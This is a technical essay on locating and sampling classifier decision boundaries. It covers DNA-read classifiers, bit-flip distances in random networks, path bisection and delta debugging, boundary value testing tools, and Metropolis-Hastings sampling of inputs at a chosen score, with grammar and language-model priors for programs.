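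The study's main classifier is Bayesian, not a neural network. It uses the frequencies of three-letter sequences to calculate how probable a read would be under each genome, then chooses the genome with the highest probability. It classified about 82% of the reads correctly.

Of the 5,869 reads, 1,791 (30.52%) were on the boundary. These included 64.66% of the reads that the classifier got wrong and 22.81% of those it got right. The classifier was wrong on 39% of boundary reads and 9% of the others, so being on the boundary is a useful but imperfect warning of an error.

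Karr and colleagues propose two measures that give more detail. Boundary Status is the number of other labels that appear among a read's neighbours. With three viruses it can be 0, 1 or 2, and 190 reads had a Boundary Status of 2. Neighbor Similarity measures how many neighbours share the read's own label. Karr and colleagues define it with the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. If p is the share of neighbours with the read's label, their definition simplifies to

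Neighbor Similarity = 1 − √(1 − √p)

This value is 1 if all the neighbours have the read's label and 0 if none do. It falls to 0.965 if one of 404 neighbours has a different label, and to 0.46 if half do. The most extreme read in the study shared its label with only 11 neighbours, which gives 0.09.

Neighbor Similarity needs only labels, so researchers can compute it for classifiers that don't provide scores. For the Bayesian classifier, which does, Neighbor Similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability of the chosen virus. Accepting only decisions above a threshold worked about equally well with either measure. In this case, at least, much the same reads are uncertain by both measures. Computing Neighbor Similarity in full requires classifying 404 neighbours for every read, but a random sample of 20 was enough to predict the full value with an error of about 5%.

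Karr and colleagues also give summary figures for three other classifiers, including a neural network.

| Classifier | Correct | Reads on the boundary | Mean Neighbor Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 81.55% | 1,791 (30.5%) | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 76.57% | 2,154 (36.7%) | 0.902 |
| Decision tree | 80.75% | 4,484 (76.4%) | 0.839 |
| Random forest | 100% | 2,173 (37.0%) | 0.990 |

The neural network's boundary was slightly larger than the Bayesian classifier's, so a large boundary isn't peculiar to the Bayesian method. This is weak evidence about modern networks, though, because the network probably had only one hidden neuron per layer, like the one described in a companion study, *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026). The random forest, a combination of many decision trees, had about as many boundary reads as the network but a much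 higher Neighbor Similarity, so its typical boundary read must have few differently labelled neighbours. The breakdown of errors on and off the boundary covers only the Bayesian classifier.

### Where the boundary thins out

Karr and colleagues found that 30.52% of reads resembling the three viruses were on the boundary. They conclude from this that the boundary contains as much as 30% of the input space, but such reads are a tiny part of the 5¹⁰¹ possible inputs. Random sequences are probably a better guide to the whole space, and 20.8% of those were on the boundary. Karr and colleagues also ran the Bayesian classifier on reads from other organisms, for which none of its three labels is correct.

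| Source of the reads | On the boundary | Labelled "adenovirus" |
|---|---|---|
| The three training viruses | 30.5% | 32.9% |
| Three other viruses | 52.0% | 47.2% |
| Human chromosome 1 | 44.6% | 45.6% |
| *P. gingivalis*, a bacterium | 24.0% | 85.6% |
| Random sequences | 20.8% | 91.2% |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 12.3% | 92.8% |

Karr and colleagues explain that the classifier labels almost all inputs far from its training data "adenovirus". When nearly all inputs in a region have the same label, few can have a differently labelled neighbour, as with AND. The human reads don't fit a simple rule about distance, because they are unrelated to the three viruses but are on the boundary more often than the training reads. Karr and colleagues couldn't explain this. The share of inputs with the most common label seems to be a better guide to the boundary's size than how foreign the inputs are.

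This limits the use of Neighbor Similarity as a measure of confidence, because an *E. coli* read may have 404 neighbours that all share its label and still be mislabelled.

Poor training data can have a similar effect. Karr and Ruane replaced each letter in the training reads with another letter with probability p, retrained the classifiers and tested them on 6,000 unaltered reads. As p rose, accuracy fell steadily until p was about 0.75 and then collapsed. The neural network's boundary stayed fairly stable until p approached 0.75, grew sharply around that value, and then began to disappear as the network labelled almost every read "adenovirus".

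Karr and Ruane leave open why the collapse comes at 0.75, but arithmetic suggests a reason. If a replaced letter is equally likely to become any of the other three, then at p = 0.75 each position has a 1/4 chance of holding each of the four letters, whatever the original was, so the training reads are pure noise. This would also explain why the collapse stayed at 0.75 when the reads were 200 letters long and when the training data were already degraded.

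In another experiment, Karr and Ruane added irrelevant reads from bacteria and other viruses to the training data, and the boundary almost vanished. This result is doubtful because, with 0.1% of the irrelevant reads added, the network labelled 1,863 of the 6,000 test reads "papillomavirus", although the training data would have contained fewer than one papillomavirus read on average. Either the network was extremely unstable or something went wrong with the labels, and Karr and Ruane hadn't yet repeated the experiment.

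### How many flips it takes to change the label

For inputs that aren't on the boundary, we can ask how many edits away the other label is. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, answer this for very wide ReLU networks with random weights, applied to strings of n bits. They prove two theorems:

- For large n, the average Hamming distance from a given string to the nearest differently labelled one is at least about √(n / (2π ln n)).
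- If we flip randomly chosen bits one after another, the average number of flips before the label changes is at least a constant times n.

For n = 1,000, the first formula gives 4.8 flips. In De Palma and colleagues' simulations, the constant in the second theorem is about 1/3, which gives roughly 330 flips. If we instead labelled every string by tossing a coin, the nearest differently labelled string would almost always be one flip away, and random flipping would take two flips on average to change the label.

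A rough argument explains the gap between 4.8 and 330. De Palma and colleagues show that one flip changes the logit, scaled to a typical size of 1, by a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 2/√n, or 0.063 for n = 1,000. The changes from random flips partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so h flips typically change the logit by 2√(h/n). This reaches 1, enough to bring a typical logit to 0, when h = n/4, or 250 flips.

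Now suppose we choose the best flip each time. The largest of n random changes is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for n = 1,000. The best flip therefore changes the logit by about 0.235, so a little over four flips are enough. In general, the number needed is about √(n / (8 ln n)). This estimate assumes the changes are independent, which isn't quite true. In the full proof, the 8 becomes 2π.

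De Palma and colleagues also prove that the distance to the nearest differently labelled string is proportional to the size of the logit. For these networks, then, a score near 0.5 does mean that the other label is close. On the same scale, the distance is roughly

(|z(x)| / 2) × √(n / ln n)

This formula gives an estimate of the boundary's size. A string is one flip from the other label when |z(x)| is below about 2√(ln n / n). Since the logits follow a normal distribution, about 42% of strings should meet this condition for n = 50, 33% for n = 100 and 29% for n = 150. When De Palma and colleagues checked every neighbour of a random string in each of 1,000 random networks, they found 45.4%, 38.3% and 29.1%. The share of strings on the boundary falls slowly as strings get longer, and the estimate for n = 1,000 is 13%.

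The theorems describe typical random networks, but training can produce an atypical one. De Palma and colleagues give the example of a network trained to output the last bit of its input, where every string, however long, is one flip from the other label. The distance also depends on the activation function. With tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, it still grows with n at the same rate, but it can be exponentially smaller in deep networks.

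De Palma and colleagues turned MNIST digits into strings of 784 black or white pixels and trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. After training, the average distance from a random string to the other label was still close to the theoretical value of 4.33 flips, while real digits were much further away. In a related comparison over 20 networks, the average distance was 10.47 flips for correctly classified test images and 2.30 for misclassified ones. The measured distances come from a greedy search that flips the most effective pixel at each step, so the true distances may be shorter. On random networks with up to 150 inputs, the greedy search agreed closely with an exhaustive one.

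Misclassified digits and DNA reads were both close to the boundary. But real digits were further from the boundary than random strings, while viral reads were on it more often than random sequences. This is probably because odd and even digits are easy to separate, so training can push the boundary away from them, whereas the three viruses produce overlapping reads, so the boundary has to pass through the middle of them.

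## Finding boundary pairs by moving between inputs

The simplest way to find a boundary pair is to take two inputs with different labels and turn one into the other, one edit at a time. At least one of the edits must change the label. This method needs only labels, so it also works on classifiers whose scores are unavailable.

### Paths and bisection

Suppose two strings x and y have different labels and differ at k positions. Replacing the differing symbols one by one gives a path x₀ = x, x₁, ..., x_k = y, in which each string is a neighbour of the next. Since x and y have different labels, at least one step changes the label, and the strings before and after that step are a boundary pair. Karr and Ruane point out that this holds for any classifier, as long as some sequence of permitted edits connects the two inputs.

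Checking every string on a k-step path takes k − 1 classifier calls, because we already know the labels of the two ends. Bisection works as it does between two images, with the string halfway along the path as the midpoint. It takes about log₂(k) calls, so if k is 64, it needs 6 calls instead of 63. With three or more labels, the midpoint may have a label that neither end has. Bisection still finds a boundary pair, but perhaps not between the two original labels.

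As with images, bisection finds only one of the label changes on a path. For parity on 11 bits, a path that flips every bit has 11 label changes. In the toy classifier, a path from no loops to four loops changes label only once, because each new loop raises the score. But the four loops can be added in 24 orders, and together these paths cross the boundary at 12 different pairs, so even checking every step of one path finds only one of the 12.

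A shortest path also never changes a position where x and y agree. If both programs begin with "loop", no shortest path between them can show whether that loop affects the classification. Testing this requires a pair of endpoints that differ at the first position.

### Paths, walks and crawls among DNA reads

Karr and colleagues compared several ways of exploring the boundary of their Bayesian classifier of viral DNA. They drew direct paths from 25 reads to every read with a different label, replacing the differing letters from left to right. They ran 600 random walks of 2,000 steps, half from ordinary reads and half from boundary strings, and noted each change of label. They also ran 100 crawls, which could move only to unvisited boundary strings. Efficiency is the number of boundary strings found per call to the classifier.

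| Method | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Direct paths | 16.73% |
| Random walks from reads | 5.82% |
| Random walks from boundary strings | 5.87% |
| Crawling along the boundary | 0.25% |

The direct paths took about 75 calls each, so an efficiency of 16.73% means 12 or 13 boundary strings per path. Each label change contributes two of these strings, so there were about six changes per path. Bisection would have found one of the six in about seven calls, an efficiency of nearly 30%, provided that different paths didn't keep leading to the same pairs. Bisection therefore takes fewer calls per boundary pair, while checking the whole path shows how often it crosses the boundary.

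Trying several paths between the same two reads was no more efficient than trying one. Karr and colleagues suspect these paths often cross the boundary in the same places. New endpoints are easy to find because their dataset contains more than 11 million pairs of reads with different labels.

Even a full check misses many boundary strings, because it compares each string only with the one before it. Karr and colleagues tested all the neighbours of each string on paths between randomly chosen training reads, and found that 42.5% of the strings were on the boundary. But many of these strings are unnatural. Halfway along a left-to-right path, the string is the first half of one read joined to the second half of another, and it may not occur in any virus.

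All 600 random walks crossed the boundary. Karr and colleagues explain that this would be very unlikely if the boundary were thin, but the boundary's size alone doesn't determine how often a walk crosses it. On strings of 11 bits, a long random walk would change label at every step for parity but only about once in 11 steps for "copy bit 1", although their boundaries are equally large. For AND, it would typically change label about once in a thousand steps. The DNA walks changed label at about 2.9% of steps, or once every 34.

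Walks do worse than direct paths partly because they drift away from real reads. In 2,000 steps, a walk changes each of the 101 letters about 20 times, so most of the strings it visits are effectively random. Boundary strings are rarer among these than among the viral reads. Restarting the walk from a new read every hundred steps or so would probably help.

This drift also explains why starting on the boundary made almost no difference. The walk scrambles its starting string many times over, so the starting point would stop mattering even if the boundary were thin. Karr and colleagues take the result as further evidence that the boundary isn't thin, but comparing only the first few dozen steps would test this better.

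Crawling scored so badly because each step classified all 404 neighbours to produce one boundary string, a rate of 0.25%. Stopping at the first suitable neighbour would take far fewer classifier calls. Of the 100 crawls, 64 were still running after 250 steps. The other 36 reached a dead end after 5 to 242 steps, with no unvisited boundary string to move to. Karr and colleagues conclude that the boundary is "hairy" and that the dead ends are the tips of its hairs.

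The dead ends may be due more to the crawling rule than to the boundary. Classifying a string's neighbours shows which have a different label, but not which of those with the same label are also on the boundary. The crawls therefore seem to have changed label at every step, and Karr and colleagues report that the labels alternated. Under that rule, a crawl on "copy bit 1" gets stuck after one step even though every string is on the boundary, because each string has only one neighbour with a different label.

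In a separate test, Karr and colleagues tried to connect pairs of boundary strings by paths that never left the boundary, and all of their nearly 100 attempts succeeded. The boundary therefore seems to be connected near the training data, and a crawl that reaches a dead end can back up and try another way.

### A path between two programs

Programs add a difficulty that DNA strings don't have, because some of the versions along the path may not compile. Take a C function that returns item i of an array of n numbers:

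```
int get(int *a, int n, int i) {
    return a[i];
}
```

A repaired version first checks that the item exists:

```
int get(int *a, int n, int i) {
    int ok = i >= 0 && i < n;
    if (ok) {
        return a[i];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

A line-by-line comparison, or diff, shows four new lines: the declaration of `ok`, the line that opens the "if", its closing bracket, and `return -1`. We can add any subset of these lines to the original, which gives 16 versions, including the two we started with. Only 6 compile, because the opening line and the closing bracket must appear together, and the "if" requires the declaration of `ok`.

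Ordering the pieces by dependency, so that `ok` exists before anything uses it, removes some of the broken versions but not all, because adding the two brackets one at a time always produces a version with only one. Editing the syntax tree avoids this by replacing the subtree `return a[i];` with the whole "if" statement in one edit. That leaves three pieces: declare `ok`, wrap the return in the "if", and add `return -1`. Three of their six possible orders put the declaration before the "if", and every version in those three orders compiles.

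Suppose a vulnerability detector flags the original but not the repaired version. If its label changes when we declare `ok`, the detector is responding to a comparison that nothing uses yet. If the label changes when we add the "if", it is responding to the check itself, at least in this context. But a detector that requires both the "if" and `return -1` will change its label at whichever we add last, so we should try all three orders before attributing the change to one edit.

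We could instead keep the single-line edits and skip any version that doesn't compile. But the two versions on either side of the label change may then be several edits apart, and we wouldn't know which of those edits mattered.

Programmers worked on this problem long before anyone studied it in classifiers. Zeller (1999) describes a new release of the debugger GDB that stopped working for one user after 178,000 lines had changed. Zeller's method, delta debugging, applies subsets of the changes to the old version and tests whether the resulting program works, fails or doesn't build. The search starts with a few large groups of changes and splits them into smaller ones if none gives a usable result. Smaller groups are less likely to break the program, but each test then rules out less.

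The GDB changes affected 8,721 places in the code. If every intermediate version had built, bisection would have needed about 14 tests. A version of delta debugging that also used information about the program's structure took 98 tests, or about an hour, to isolate a single changed line. To apply the method to a classifier, we use the classifier's label in place of the test of whether the program works, but we still run the compiler and record no result for versions that don't compile.

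### Ranking pairs by how sharply the output changes

Software testers look for boundaries because programmers often make mistakes there, such as writing "less than" where they needed "less than or equal". Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, adapt the derivative from calculus to programs. For a program P and inputs a and b, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

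ratio(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

The ratio is high when similar inputs give very different outputs. Since d_in and d_out can be any distance functions, the definition also covers strings, trees and graphs. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) then defines a boundary as a set of input pairs with high ratios.

*Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) illustrates the ratio with a function that converts a number of bytes into readable text. It uses two measures of the distance between outputs: the difference in length and the Jaccard distance, which here is the share of distinct characters that appear in only one of the two outputs.

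| Inputs | Outputs | Ratio by length | Ratio by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 9B and 10B | 1 | 0.75 |
| 999,949,999 and 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB and 1.0 GB | 2 | 0.63 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 0.43 |
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 99,951 and 99,952 | 100.0 kB and 100.0 kB | 0 | 0 |

Both measures prefer 99,949 and 99,950 to the wider pair below it, but they disagree about which pair should come first.

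The simplest output distance for a classifier is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. Every boundary pair then has a ratio of 1, the highest possible when we count single edits, so we can use the ratio to find boundary pairs but not to rank them. We can rank them if we use the difference in score instead. In the toy classifier, adding a second loop to a program raises the score by 0.462, while adding the first or third raises it by 0.222 and adding the fourth by 0.04, so the boundary pairs come first. Differences in logits would rank all these pairs equally, because each added loop raises the logit by 2. The difference in score measures steepness, so it can also rank a pair that doesn't cross the boundary above one that does. For example, an edit that raises the score from 0.55 to 0.95 ranks above one that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second edit switches the label.

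Dobslaw and colleagues built a tool, AutoBVA, that searches for pairs with high ratios. Its better search method needs only one starting input. It picks a direction, such as adding to one of the numbers, and takes larger and larger steps until the output changes enough. Then it bisects to find where the change occurs. The same approach works on strings or programs, with more and more edits applied until the label changes. Dobslaw and colleagues warn that the ratio may be almost flat away from a boundary, which would give a hill-climbing search no direction to follow.

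A search that keeps only the pairs with the highest ratios may return many that show the same boundary. To avoid this, *SETBVE* (2026) keeps an archive of pairs, sorted into cells by features such as the length of the inputs and the kinds of output. Each cell holds only the pair with the highest ratio found so far, so a pair with a modest ratio is kept if it is the best in its cell. The method creates new pairs by random sampling and by altering pairs already in the archive. A further step looks for more pairs near the best ones, to trace the boundary between them.

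For a function that handles dates, SETBVE filled about 52–80% of the cells that any method had reached, depending on its settings, while AutoBVA filled 5.47%. The comparison favours SETBVE because it is designed to fill cells, whereas AutoBVA is designed to find high ratios and usually found higher ones. *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) shows the difference more directly by plotting the pairs each tool found for a function that sorts people into weight categories. AutoBVA found only a handful of pairs between "normal" and "overweight", while SETBVE found pairs along that boundary across a wide range of heights and weights.

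Both tools mainly handle numbers, for which a small change is easy to define. A "small shift" is harder to define for a string, so Akbarova has a language model write the search strategies. The system, ABEX, keeps SETBVE's archive and revises its strategies according to what they find. On 20 functions, including a password checker and a sorting algorithm, it found boundaries for strings and arrays as well as numbers, for a few dollars per run. Akbarova had no earlier automated tool of this kind to compare it with on strings and arrays. The total number of boundaries in these functions is unknown, so the number ABEX missed is also unknown.

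These studies tested ordinary functions, but a neural classifier is also a function with observable output. For a code classifier, the archive's cells could record program length and which parts of the program differ within the pair. The two programs in an archived pair may be many edits apart, particularly when a cell has only one candidate. If their labels differ, bisection can find a pair with different labels that is only one edit apart.

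## Sampling inputs at a chosen score

Searching along paths finds boundary pairs, but many of the inputs are implausible, like the DNA strings that join half of one read to half of another. Sampling instead draws inputs at random, with higher probability for those that are both plausible and score close to a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.95.

The method comes from Bayes-TrEx, which Booth and colleagues built for image classifiers. To use it on programs, we have to replace the source of plausible inputs and the random edit.

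### A prior, a target and a tolerance

Bayes-TrEx starts with a prior over inputs, a probability distribution that gives plausible inputs a high probability. The researcher then picks a target score t. The goal is to sample from the prior, restricted to the level set of inputs that score exactly t. Drawing inputs from the prior and keeping only those in the level set doesn't work, because a random image has no chance of scoring exactly t. A random walk also fails, because every input off the level set has a weight of 0, so the weights don't show which moves lead closer to it.

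Booth and colleagues therefore widen the level set. Each input x gets the weight

weight(x) = prior(x) × exp(−(score(x) − t)² / (2σ²))

The second factor, the score weight, is 1 when an input's score equals the target and falls along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve as the score moves away from it. The tolerance σ, which Bayes-TrEx sets to 0.05, controls how fast the weight falls. With that tolerance and a target of 0.5, an input that scores 0.55 has a weight of 0.61, one that scores 0.6 has 0.14, and one that scores 0.7 has 0.0003.

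An image can have equal scores for "1" and "7" without being ambiguous between them, because with ten classes both scores could be near 0. Bayes-TrEx adds a second Gaussian factor that favours images where the lower of the two scores exceeds every other class's score by about 0.5.

The walk changes the input to an image generator instead of editing pixels directly, because most combinations of pixel values don't look like anything recognizable. The generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. For handwritten digits, the list has five numbers, each with a normal prior. The possible lists make up the generator's latent space. Each step adds a little random noise to the current list, generates an image from the new list, scores the image and computes its weight. The walk then accepts or rejects the move by the usual rule. This procedure is the Metropolis-Hastings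 algorithm, the most common form of MCMC.

*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, uses this walk for digits. Bayes-TrEx instead samples digits with a method that follows gradients. It keeps a random walk for CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, because the drawing software has no gradient. Of the inputs in these experiments, the CLEVR scenes are the most like programs. An object's position is continuous, but its colour comes from a fixed list, and a proposal either keeps the colour or picks another. Each step took 3.75 seconds, so 500 samples took about half an hour.

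### What the samplers found

The earlier paper began with drawings of a triangle on top of a rectangle, where wide drawings were houses and slim ones were rockets. The researchers knew the prior exactly because they wrote the drawing program. Their classifier was 97.3% accurate. With a target of 0.5, the sampled drawings averaged a score of 0.51. Most either had proportions between those of a house and a rocket or were extreme in some way, such as having a very low rectangle. Sampling directly from the prior produced far fewer ambiguous drawings.

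In Bayes-TrEx, how close the samples came to the target varied a lot:

| Target | Mean score of samples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 for "4" | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Scores of 0.5 for "1" and "7" | 0.49 for each | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Score of 1 for "two blue spheres" | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Score of 1 for "two cylinders", in scenes without cylinders | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The last row shows how Booth and colleagues look for confident mistakes. They remove a class from the prior, then sample inputs that score highly for that class. Every confident sample must be an error, so nobody has to label it. For digits, they trained a generator on every digit except one. The errors had mean scores between 0.95 and 0.99 and included thin 8s that the classifier labeled as 1s. The sampler also found some confident "two cylinders" errors, which the test set did not contain, although the mean score of 0.55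 shows that many of its samples fell well short of the target.

How often the sampler found ambiguous digits depended heavily on the generator. The earlier examples came from a variational autoencoder, which compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, somewhat blurred. A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes sharper digits, but the sampler rarely found ambiguous ones when it used a GAN as the prior. Either the GAN's latent space is hard to explore, or the classifier is rarely unsure about sharp digits. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to split its score evenly between the correct digit and the next one up. Sampling with the GAN then succeeded for all ten such pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier is rarely unsure about sharp digits.

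The conclusion is plausible, but the test was easy because the new classifier was meant to be ambiguous about every 0, and 0s make up roughly a tenth of the prior. The result shows that the sampler can find a target region of that size, but not that it would find a small one if it existed.

Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits. The one that had also trained on unlabelled handwritten digits was more accurate overall (71% versus 61%) but less accurate on sampled images with high scores (72% versus 80%). They take this as a sign of overconfidence, but they labelled only 100 images per classifier, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

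In *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to robot controllers. The prior covers obstacle arrangements or target positions, and a measure of behaviour, such as how far the robot strays from a straight line, replaces the score. In one case, they sampled the targets that a simulated robot arm came closest to reaching, and all of them lay to the left of a divider. After they made the controller keep further from the divider, it also succeeded with targets on the right.

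Zhou and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative of drawing many inputs from the prior and keeping the few closest to the target. If they drew too few, the selected inputs barely showed the behaviour, and if they drew too many, the selected inputs were all extreme and much alike.

### A run on the toy classifier

The toy classifier is small enough to follow a sampler by hand. In this example, every four-statement program is equally plausible, the target score is 0.5, and σ is 0.1.

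| Loops | Programs | Score | Score weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.000036 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.269 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.953 | 0.000036 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.000005 |

Each proposal switches one randomly chosen statement. A run that starts with no loops might go like this:

| Current program | Proposal | Ratio of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| step step step step | step step loop step | 1,900 | Accept |
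| step step loop step | loop step loop step | 1 | Accept |
| loop step loop step | loop step loop loop | 0.0005 | Reject |
| loop step loop step | loop step step step | 1 | Accept |
| loop step step step | step step step step | 0.0005 | Reject |

The walk reaches the boundary programs almost at once and then rarely leaves them. When the current program has two loops, half of the proposals add a third, and the walk accepts about one in 2,000 of these. In the long run, about 40% of the samples have one loop and 60% have two, because four programs have one loop and six have two. Only about one sample in 4,000 has any other number of loops.

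The samples' average score is 0.55, but none of them scores 0.5. The sampler found programs on either side of a jump in the score, and readers given only the average would wrongly conclude that it had found ambiguous programs. The standard deviation of 0.23 is a sign of this, and a histogram of the scores would make it obvious.

### Correcting for unequal numbers of moves

Switching a statement is a symmetric proposal, since the walk is as likely to propose the reverse switch. Insertions and deletions are not symmetric. The Hastings correction compensates by including the probability q of proposing each move. The walk accepts a move from x to x′ with probability

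min(1, [weight(x′) / weight(x)] × [q(x′ → x) / q(x → x′)])

Suppose the sampler chooses insertion and deletion equally often. To insert a statement into a program of n statements, it picks one of n + 1 places and one of two types, so each insertion has probability 1/2 × 1/(n + 1) × 1/2. To undo it, the sampler picks one of n + 1 statements to delete, with probability 1/2 × 1/(n + 1). The reverse move is twice as likely as the forward one, so an insertion carries a factor of 2 and a deletion a factor of 1/2. Repeated statements don't affect this, because there are two ways to insert a second "loop" beside an existing one and two ways to delete it.

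Suppose programs can have from zero to four statements and all 31 possible programs are equally plausible. If we ignore the classifier and leave out the correction, the walk spends a fifth of its time at each length, because it is as likely to add a statement as to delete one. It should spend 52% of its time at four statements, because 16 of the 31 programs have that length. The correction restores this share by rejecting half of the deletions. Without it, we might conclude that short programs are typical of the target score when only the proposal favoured them.

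### A grammar as the prior

A uniform prior doesn't work for real programs because most strings of symbols aren't programs. The simplest prior that produces only valid syntax is a grammar with rule probabilities. For example, in a grammar for arithmetic, an expression could be an operation on two smaller expressions with probability 0.3 and a variable with probability 0.7. The operation is + or *, with equal probability, and the variable is a, b, c or d, also with equal probability. The prior probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of these choices, which is 0.0046 for a + d and 0.00012 for a + b * c.

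The rule probabilities also control program size. If p is the chance of choosing an operation, each expression directly contains 2p smaller ones on average. The average tree has 2.5 nodes when p is 0.3 and 10 when p is 0.45. Above 0.5, some expressions never stop growing (a third of them at 0.6), so the probabilities of the finished expressions add up to less than 1.

The natural proposal is to cut off a random subtree and grow a new one from the grammar. *A Concept Learning Approach to Multisensory Object Perception* (2014) credits this move to Goodman and colleagues (2008), and *Time Series Structure Discovery via Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2016) uses it to find formulas that describe a series of measurements. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) proves that it samples from the right distribution when the walk accepts a move with probability

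min(1, [N / N′] × [L′ / L])

N and N′ are the numbers of nodes in the old and new trees. L and L′ measure how well each program fits some data. For a classifier, we can replace L and L′ with the score weights.

The prior does not appear in this formula because it cancels. For example, replacing b * c with d in a + b * c gives an expression that is 38 times as probable under the prior. But the sampler is also more likely to propose this move than its reverse. It proposes the move by picking one of five nodes and growing d, with probability 1/5 × 0.175, and the reverse by picking one of three nodes and growing b * c, with probability 1/3 × 0.0046. The ratio of the reverse probability to the forward one is 0.044, and 38 × 0.044 is 5/3, which is N/N′. The sampler therefore never has to compute the prior. It can also reach any program in one step, because it can always pick the root and regrow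 the whole tree.

Rule probabilities can be estimated from existing programs. Perov and Wood (2014), in *Learning Probabilistic Programs*, counted how often each rule occurs in human-written programs that generate random numbers, then smoothed the counts so that a rule absent from this small collection could still occur. Their grammar also tracks types, so it never puts a number where a condition belongs, and it replaces operations that can crash with safe versions, such as a logarithm that returns 0 for negative numbers. Their sampler looked for programs whose output had a chosen mean, variance and two other statistics, with a Gaussian tolerance around each, like the one Bayes-TrEx places around the score.

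### A language model as the prior

Programs drawn from a grammar are valid but rarely look like anything a person would write. A language model trained on code gives a more realistic prior. It assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the product of these is the probability of the program. But it also gives some probability to invalid programs. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 500 test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of them fitted the required grammar.

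A common remedy, constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the grammar. All the results are valid, but they are sampled with the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and finishes a valid program in 1% of cases after A and in all cases after B. Without the constraint, about 8% of the valid programs it generates start with A. Constrained decoding still starts with A 90% of the time, and then forces a valid ending.

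Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct this with Metropolis-Hastings. Each step cuts the program at a random token, uses constrained decoding to write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result using the model's probabilities and the Hastings correction. In the example, if the algorithm rewrites the whole program at each step, it accepts a proposed move from B to A only 1% of the time, which brings the share of A down to the correct 8%.

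The experiments, which used only one language model, compared three ways of choosing the cut: uniformly at random, preferably where the model was uncertain, or always at the start. After ten steps, all three came closer to the correct distribution than constrained decoding alone. Always cutting at the start did best, with an average improvement of about 5 times, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 times for the other two.

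To sample at a chosen score, we multiply the acceptance ratio by the ratio of score weights. This probably changes which cut is best. If one valid program in 10,000 scores near the target, a sampler that always starts afresh needs about 10,000 attempts to find each new one. A sampler that keeps most of the current program has a better chance of staying near the target. But cutting at a random token always rewrites the end of the program and rarely the beginning. In a program of 100 tokens, a uniform cut changes the first token in only about 1% of proposals. Regrowing a subtree can change only the first statement. The same acceptance rule works for smaller edits, such as renaming one variable.

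### How the sampling can fail

A tolerance that is too narrow stops the walk from moving. In the toy classifier, all six programs with two loops score exactly 0.731. If that is the target and each edit switches a single statement, the walk has to pass through a program with one loop or three to get from one of these six to another. With σ = 0.1, it leaves a two-loop program about once in 23 steps. With σ = 0.05, it leaves about once in 37,000 steps, and with σ = 0.02 it effectively never does. Every sample is then exactly on target, but they are all the same program. The problem can be detected from the acceptance rate, the share of proposals that the walk accepts, which is close to zero. Adding swaps to the permitted edits would solve it, because a swap leads directly from one two-loop program to another.

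Zhou and colleagues use the prior to set the tolerance σ. They decide what share of prior samples should count as close to the target, find the distance from the target that includes this share, and divide that distance by √3, because a uniform distribution with that half-width has standard deviation σ. With discrete inputs, the share can jump as the distance grows. For the toy classifier and a target of 0.5, it jumps from 0% to 62.5% at a distance of 0.231, so the smallest σ this rule allows is 0.231/√3 ≈ 0.133.

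A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the walk is exploring. If variable names don't affect a classifier's score, a walk that mostly renames variables will accept nearly every change and still end with almost the program it started from. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a stuck walk on a network that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, with every 28 by 28 grid of pixels at 256 brightness levels treated as equally plausible. The sampler has no target score. It keeps a running estimate of how many inputs have each logit and favours rare logits, so that it should eventually visit all logits equally often. A version that changed random pixels stayed between logits of −55 and −53 for all 60 million steps, which took about ten days. Using gradients to choose the pixels let the sampler cover everything from −55 to 18.

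Even the second walk can give wrong estimates. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer than those near −55. But only 256^784 images are possible, or about e^4347, and the sampler found at least one near 18, so the true ratio must be smaller. The estimate evidently hadn't settled, and they acknowledge that they have no proof that their method converges.

Walks can also fail to find their way back from far outside the boundary region, where the score is nearly flat. Programs with logits of 20 and 10 both score almost exactly 1, so with a target score of 0.5 and σ = 0.1, their weights differ by only 0.2%. Measuring the tolerance in logits avoids this. With a target logit of 0 and a tolerance of 5, the program with logit 10 has about 400 times the weight of the program with logit 20.

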